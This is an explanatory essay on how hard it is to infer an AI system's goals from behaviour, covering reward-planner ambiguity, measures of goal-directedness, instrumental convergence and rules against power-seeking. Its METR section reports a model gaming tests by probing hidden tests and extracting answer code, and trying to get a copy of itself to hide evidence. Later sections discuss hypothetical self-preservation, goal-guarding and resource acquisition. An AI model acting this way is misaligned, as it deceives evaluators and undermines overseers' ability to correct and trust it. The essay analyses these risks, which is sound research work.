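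They divide an agent into two parts. The reward function, *R*, gives every action in every situation a number for how much the agent wants to take it. This is a description of the agent's goals, which may differ from the reward it received in training. The planner, *p*, turns those goals into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, along with its biases and mistakes. The agent's policy, π, is what it does in each situation:

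*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out both *p* and *R*. For any reward function at all, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour, so a strange enough planner can reconcile any behaviour with any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann write out three pairs that always fit, which they call degenerate:

| Pair | What the system wants | How it chooses | What the scores of 90% and 40% mean |
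|---|---|---|---|
| (*p*_π, 0) | Nothing; every action is worth 0 | It would behave this way whatever it wanted | Both scores are habits |
| (*p*_g, *R*_π) | To give exactly the answers it gives, which are worth 1, while all others are worth 0 | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward | It succeeded completely, and wanted 60% of its proofs to be wrong |
| (−*p*_g, −*R*_π) | To avoid exactly the answers it gives, which are worth −1, while all others are worth 0 | It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | It failed completely, and hates its right answers as much as its wrong ones |

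We can reverse the obvious explanation in the same way by supposing that the system aims to give wrong answers to everything but fails so often that 90% of its programs work.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, given a reasonable programming language, the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be, so Occam's razor doesn't justify rejecting them as too contrived, as most people would. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose that the shortest program for the system's behaviour is a million bits long. Any pair that fits the behaviour generates it when we run the planner on the reward function, so no such pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The greedy pair in the second row is barely longer, because its reward function is just "1 for whatever that program does and 0 for anything else". Reversing an explanation also adds little length, since it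 takes only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is probably more complicated than the degenerate explanations, because it has to specify which of an agent's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Their argument concerns humans, who have intricate biases and disagree about what is rational. But the proofs about the degenerate explanations apply equally to machines.

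More observation would not solve the problem, since the observer in these proofs already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Yet people regularly judge one another's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these can't come from observation alone. Davidson's principle of charity looks like an assumption of this kind. Such assumptions work fairly well among humans because humans are alike. With an alien mind, the assumption that it wants the right answer may be false.

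### Experiments that narrow the field

In practice, nobody needs to take seriously a system that hates every answer it gives. If we assume that a system is reasonably good at getting what it wants, only a few explanations of its 40% on proofs are left, and experiments can help to separate them:

| Experiment | Weak at proofs | Able but not trying | Able, but the test gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
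| Raise the stakes | Stays near 40% | Rises if it values the stakes | Stays near 40% |
| Offer a choice between code and proofs | Could choose either | Probably avoids proofs | Could choose either |
| Give it a little training on proofs | Rises slowly | May rise quickly | May rise quickly |
| Test the steps of a proof separately | Fails some steps | Passes steps that it neglects in whole proofs | Passes if the new format removes the obstacle |

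Each experiment has a weakness. Raising the stakes works only if the examiner offers something that changes how hard the system tries, which Zhou and Ackerman's attractive prizes did not do. A system that chooses code over proofs may dislike proofs, or it may expect to fail at them.

Training can create an ability as well as reveal one. Many image networks once gave the label "elephant" to a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, which suggested that they couldn't recognise things by shape. Firestone describes how Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose texture didn't indicate the answer, and those networks then labelled the cat correctly. The experiment doesn't show how much of their ability to use shape they had before this training. The amount of training needed can be a clue. If ten worked examples raised our system's score on proofs from 40% to 85%, it could hardly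 have learned the mathematics from them.

Testing the steps of a proof separately lets us estimate what score to expect. Suppose that each proof has five steps and the system gets 83% of steps right when tested on them one at a time. If the steps are independent, it should complete about 39% of the proofs (0.83⁵), so a score of 40% is as good as we could expect. If it gets 98% of steps right, it should complete about 90% of the proofs, and a score of 40% would suggest that something was stopping it from using its ability.

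### Measuring goal-directedness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) used this kind of comparison in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it like this:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

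A model that does no better than chance gets 0, and one that makes full use of its abilities gets 1, even if those abilities are poor. This measure is close to effort in the simple model of a score.

The tasks involved imaginary wooden blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so a good estimate required several. The researchers separately asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it estimated every block that well. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 17, and the model's actual ones 16. Its goal-directedness would be (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

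In another task, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers, while the program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. A final task combined building with measuring.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all from early 2025 or before, and found that most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

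Goal-directedness differed from performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers they were given plans for, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they scored lower for goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar when the researchers knocked down a half-built tower to see whether the model would start again, a more direct test of persistence.

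Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what it could have done. This is some evidence that a lack of encouragement wasn't the only cause of the shortfall, though the encouragement may have been the wrong kind.

The method assumes that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones and that the model understands how the parts fit together. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that they nearly always had the right plan, though some tasks needed a hint. They also ruled out the length of the text as the cause of the decline. But stacking blocks is a narrow test, and the researchers had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because those models often invented the program's replies. Current models might do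 much better than the ones tested.

Everitt and colleagues measured only how much a model pursued the goal in its instructions. A model that took too few measurements may also have been pursuing another goal from training, such as finishing quickly or keeping its answers short. People make similar compromises when their goals compete.

A high score for goal-directedness doesn't reveal a system's final goal, since a system scheming toward a hidden goal could also build excellent towers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that success becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable.

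### Eleven hours or 270

So far it has been clear what counted as a right answer, but METR (2026) had to decide this for itself in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR usually reports a 50% time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this does not measure how long the model can keep running.

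METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task. Sol sometimes planted code in its early submissions to get information about the hidden tests, and on one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on what to do with these attempts:

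| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

An example shows how the estimates can be so far apart. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at very long tasks, succeeding honestly in 6, cheating in 8 and failing in 6. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure (6 out of 20), 50% if we ignore the cheating attempts (6 out of 12), and 70% if cheating counts as success (14 out of 20). Tasks of this length would be beyond its time horizon by the first method, exactly at it by the second and well within it by the third.

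METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest estimate is far outside the range where METR trusts its tests, and according to the news site The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other results that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

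Each way of counting suits a different idea of success. An employer who wanted working software would count cheating as failure, since a program that passes only because its author found the answers may be useless. Someone who wanted to know whether a model could break into a protected system would find the cheating more interesting than the honest work. Extracting hidden source code takes skill, though not the skill METR set out to measure.

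In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Sol's behaviour fits at least two pairs of planner and reward function. Sol might want to solve the tasks but sometimes pursue that goal badly, or it might want to pass the tests and pursue that goal very well. The lowest estimate measures Sol's performance against the first goal and the highest against the second, but neither is evidence of which goal it has. METR thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a further experiment could make the rules clearer. A model that had misunderstood them should then stop cheating, whereas one that only wanted to pass might stop only where it expected somebody to notice.

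METR was partly reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR already gave some reason for this concern, because they included attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

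## Predicting where a mind with unfamiliar goals would outperform humans

A test score may not show what a system's goals are, which makes it hard to predict what the system will do outside the test. People can often predict what a clever agent will achieve without knowing how, but only when they know what it wants.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to predict either player's moves, and in any given position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better is a prediction that Kasparov will win. When a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict the turns but is confident that they will arrive. For that, he only has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

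One commenter thought it wasn't strange that we could predict a result without predicting the actions that produce it, because we can do the same with a thermostat. We can't say when it will turn the heating on unless we know the weather and how many people will be in the room, but we can say what the temperature will be. The commenter added that when a result stays the same while the actions vary, we can tell that something is controlling it. This suggests a way to discover an unknown goal, but it takes repeated observation, and the situation we care about most may arise only once.

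Suppose a chess player gets the result he wants 80% of the time and each of the other two results 10% of the time. If we know he wants to win, we should expect him to win 80% of his games. If he is equally likely to want a win, a draw or a loss, the chance that he wins is (80 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 33%. He is equally skilful in both cases, but in the second his skill doesn't help us predict the result.

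We can still make some predictions without knowing a mind's goals. If Yudkowsky's friend were driving to a destination we didn't know, we could expect him to stop for petrol when the tank was low and to avoid hitting walls, because almost any journey requires a working car.

### Design, inheritance and instrumental reasons

Bostrom describes three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence would want. If its designers gave it the goal they intended, we can expect it to pursue that goal, more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. If it was made by copying a person's brain in detail, it might inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them. And if we know almost nothing about its final goals, we can still predict some of what it would want by asking what it would need to achieve nearly any goal.

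The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin show why we can't safely assume that designers succeed in giving a system the goals they intended. Language models are not copies of anyone's brain, but they learn from human writing, so they may inherit from humans in a looser sense. If a mind's goals are truly unfamiliar, neither its designers' intentions nor its inheritance from humans helps much with prediction, and we have to rely on what it would need to achieve those goals. Bostrom thinks this method works better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to recognise what would help them.

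Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents would pursue certain instrumental goals because these make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations. The five goals he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had similarly argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives" to survive, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless someone acted to prevent it.

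An agent's reasons to preserve its goals, acquire knowledge and develop technology all have limits. It might simplify its own goals if part of them took up a lot of memory and rarely mattered. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need much knowledge of its own. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain. New technology also has to be useful enough to justify the resources spent developing it and learning to use it.

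Bostrom thinks the limits on resources are weaker than they look. With good enough technology, an agent could eventually gain access to much of the universe by launching a single self-reproducing space probe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences, or computers to work out how to run the planet better.

### Three end states behind one door

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this idea in 2021. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most goals is to keep more options open.

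Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to end state A, while the right door lets the agent choose among B, C and D. We don't know the agent's goal, so each end state is equally likely to be its favourite. The right door is best for three quarters of the possible goals. For any goal that ranks A highest, we can swap A with B, C or D and get three others that favour the right door. We can therefore predict that the agent will probably choose the right door without knowing its goal.

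The example assumes both doors are equally easy to open. Suppose the agent gives each end state a random value between 0 and 1, and opening the right door subtracts 0.25 from the value of the end state it leads to. The right door is then best for only about 50% of goals, so a moderate penalty removes the whole advantage.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have but not rational to pursue, because pursuing it has downsides. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, since that would delay the milk. Gallow argues that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so replying that the downsides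 would be small for a superintelligence already assumes something about its desires.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and finds that none of the accounts it considers supports the conclusion that a superintelligent AI would be dangerous. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely. Buying a lottery ticket promotes wealth in this sense, but that alone doesn't make it a sensible purchase.

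### Desires drawn at random

Gallow then asks what we could predict about Sia, an imaginary superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each way the world could turn out gets a random value, independent of all the others, and Sia chooses the action with the highest expected value. She is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, but when there are three or more, some are more likely than others to be her favourite.

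One of the biases Gallow finds is towards actions that leave less to chance. If an action could lead to several outcomes, its expected value is an average of several random numbers, and averages are less often extreme. An action with a certain outcome is more likely to be very good or very bad by Sia's standards, and she can ignore it if it is bad. In Gallow's model, the spread of an action's expected value is proportional to:

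√(sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes)

If the values an agent assigns to outcomes are drawn independently at random with a standard deviation of 1, an action's expected value has a standard deviation of 1 when its outcome is certain and 0.5 when it has four equally likely outcomes. Suppose that Sia, an artificial agent, has one action of the first kind and two of the second, with no outcomes in common. If the random values follow a bell curve, she prefers the certain action about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30% of the time. This small bias toward certainty may even count against some of the goals on Bostrom's list, because Sia can't be sure what she would choose after becoming more intelligent.

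Gallow also finds that Sia would tend to preserve her desires, as Bostrom expected, and to favour choices that leave her more options later, as in the example of the two doors. He finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's fears only weakly.

The most doubtful assumption is that Sia's feelings about one possible world tell us nothing about her feelings about another. Goals usually have a pattern. A mind that likes a world with a million correct heaps of pebbles will probably like one with a million and one, so it has a use for pebbles and energy in almost any situation. When critics questioned his use of random desires, Gallow asked which probability distribution they would use instead, and said he had chosen the most natural one he could find, given the orthogonality thesis. That is a fair question for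 anyone who makes claims about "most goals". But we can predict that a mind with a patterned, far-reaching goal would often find resources useful without making a claim about all possible goals.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow accepts. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. It requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it, so it doesn't violate this requirement.

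This seems right about an agent that stops caring about something. It is less convincing if the agent foresees the change, because it then has to decide while it still has its old goal, as Häggström's paperclip machine does. So we can expect a capable machine to resist some changes it foresees, but we can't count on it to keep the same goals forever.

### The expected profile of strengths

We can use these arguments to predict which skills a mind with a patterned, long-term goal would develop if it chose for itself. Science and engineering would be among them because they serve many goals. Persuasion is not on Bostrom's list, but it follows from the need for resources when someone else controls them.

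| Kind of performance | Why the mind might work at it | When it would have no reason to |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Better predictions lead to better choices | The answer would not change any choice |
| Engineering | The same materials produce more of what it wants | The improvement would cost more than it saved |
| Persuasion | Other agents have things it needs or could get in its way | No other agent matters to its plans |
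| Music, fiction and games | Someone offers money, access or goodwill in return | Nobody offers anything useful |

The mind's knowledge would probably look patchy to us. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is how much it improves the expected result of the best decision, so information that will never affect a decision has no value. A machine that didn't depend on people might know far more than we do about materials and computing, but nothing about malaria or ancient Rome.

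Weakness in the arts or games is less certain. A mind might write songs because songs are persuasive, or because one of its goals happens to involve music. Abilities also carry over between tasks. A machine that had become extremely good at planning might beat the best human chess players soon after someone gave it a reason to play. So the profile mainly predicts which abilities the mind would seek, and only partly which ones it would have.

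We also can't predict a superintelligence's actions just from knowing its likely instrumental goals. Bostrom warns that it might pursue familiar ones through plans that would never occur to us, perhaps using physics that nobody has discovered. We would be like Yudkowsky watching Kasparov, except that we would know only the player's likely intermediate goals.

### A conjecture, a tournament and a factory

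Suppose a machine shares the Pebblesorters' goal of building as many heaps as possible with a prime number of pebbles in each. It has $10 million, and each heap costs $1.

A machine whose goal is to build prime-numbered heaps of pebbles would not choose to work on the twin prime conjecture, even though it is one of the most famous problems about primes. The conjecture says that there is no largest pair of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The machine can already check whether any heap it could build is prime, and it will run out of pebbles long before the question of a largest pair matters, so a proof would not change any heap. The work might lead to a faster test for primes, but if it would cost $200,000 and had a 5% chance of producing a test that saved $100,000, the expected saving would be only $5,000.

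It would enter a chess tournament if the prize were worth having. Suppose that the winner gets $50,000 and the other players get nothing:

| Spent on preparation | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 90% | $44,000 |
| $3,000 | 98% | $46,000 |
| $10,000 | 99.5% | $39,750 |

The machine would spend $3,000 on preparation. It would be the favourite to win, but it would turn down extra preparation that would make it stronger. A human champion who cares about rank might gladly pay the other $7,000.

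The machine is more interested in the factory. With $10 million, it could make 10 million heaps at $1 each. If it spent $1 million on a better factory, each heap would cost 80 cents, and the remaining $9 million would pay for 11.25 million heaps. Spending a second million would reduce the cost to 75 cents, but the remaining $8 million would pay for only about 10.7 million heaps, so the machine would stop after the first improvement. If it had $100 million, it would make both improvements, because it would get about 130.7 million heaps instead of the 123.75 million it would get with only the first.

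The performance of human engineers doesn't affect this calculation. The machine would stop at 80 cents whether the best human factory made heaps for 90 cents or 70, unless it could buy or copy the 70-cent design. It would overtake the 90-cent factory without any reason to notice. Human ability does matter in the chess tournament, but only because the machine has to beat human players to win the prize. If those players all got worse, the machine would prepare less.

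The machine stops improving when, by its own standards, its money would do more good elsewhere, but a mind with a smaller goal might keep going. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could repeatedly check that there were 32 and that they met the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if checking used nothing the AI cared about, it would continue and might acquire more resources to do so. If winning a chess tournament somehow served its paperclip goal and it had nothing better to do, the same AI might prepare far more than it needed to win, and so appear to have a passion for chess.

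### What training and payment change

The pebble machine decides for itself what to learn, but developers decide what a language model learns, so the model could be excellent at sonnets and tax law without having any use for them. Gallow adds that training an AI for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task than if its desires were drawn at random, though he sets this aside for the sake of argument.

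The expected profile of abilities is hard to test on current systems. Many models are good at programming, which would serve a wide range of goals, but companies trained them to program, so their skill is weak evidence of instrumental convergence. We would have better evidence if a system used its free time to acquire useful abilities that nobody had rewarded. Some models drew Mandelbrot sets in their free time, but doing so is of little use for other goals.

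Payment also changes which tasks a machine would do well. If people control its electricity and computing time, and provide more of both to machines that please them, almost anything people value becomes useful to the machine. It may write poems and prove conjectures, but only to the standard its customers can recognise and will pay for. A million-dollar prize for proving the twin prime conjecture would make the proof worth attempting for the pebble machine if it had a 40% chance of success, since the expected prize of $400,000 is twice the cost of the work. Current models may not respond to payment this way, because Zhou and Ackerman's attractive prizes did not improve the models' essays.

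Bostrom warns against relying on arrangements that make helping people the best way for a machine to achieve its own goal. We might be able to set this up for a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi, but if it later found that it could calculate more by destroying us, its behaviour would change at once.

### Predicting what a mind will refuse to do

Carlsmith thinks a mind with strange motives could still be safe if it reliably rejected certain actions. We might then be able to predict what it would not do, even if we didn't understand what it wanted.

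Carlsmith's argument depends on the difference between caring about outcomes and caring about actions. Someone who wants as little lying in the world as possible might tell one lie to prevent five. Someone who simply refuses to lie rejects any action that would be a lie, even if she will end up telling five lies later as a result. Carlsmith wants AIs to refuse to attempt to seize power in the same way. He accepts that some AIs will have to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, but they could do so only by means that don't include attempts to seize power.

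The test doesn't have to use human concepts. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which leads to honest behaviour throughout training and testing but differs from honesty in some other cases. Schmonesty and honesty might still lead to the same behaviour in every dangerous situation that the AI actually meets. People's ideas of honesty also differ in far-fetched cases, but we don't usually expect a friend to deceive us because of that. Image-recognition networks make some mistakes that no human would, but many are still reliable enough to use.

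Small errors matter more when a mind is trying to get as much of something as possible. Carlsmith suspects that recognising an unusual photograph of a cat takes a less exact concept of a cat than creating the most catlike image possible. The pebble machine could have a slightly odd idea of stealing and still reject nearly every plan we would call theft. But if its idea of a correct heap were slightly odd and it had enough resources, it could fill the world with heaps no Pebblesorter would want.

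Carlsmith admits that strange motives make it harder to predict how a mind will apply its rules in a new case. The rules also need the right weight, because a large enough prize will outweigh rules that are too weak, and rules that are too strong may make the AI too cautious to be useful. He thinks relying on strange drives to keep a superintelligence from taking power would be extremely dangerous, and that people should try very hard to avoid having to.

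In reply to the comparison with image recognition, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike anything in its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable, because developers might be able to make an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, and then train and test it thoroughly at its new level.

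The disagreement is partly about numbers. If schmonesty and honesty agree in 99.9% of unfamiliar situations, the chance that they never differ over 1,000 independent situations is about 37%. But if one difference in 100 is dangerous, the chance of no dangerous differences in those 1,000 situations is about 99%.

This calculation treats the situations as random, but a capable mind would not choose its plans at random. If it strongly wanted more pebbles and had a rule against stealing, it would have reason to look for plans that get around the rule. Carlsmith considers this one of the biggest problems with his approach, especially if the mind has many ways to take power. He is therefore more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people may still be able to restrict.
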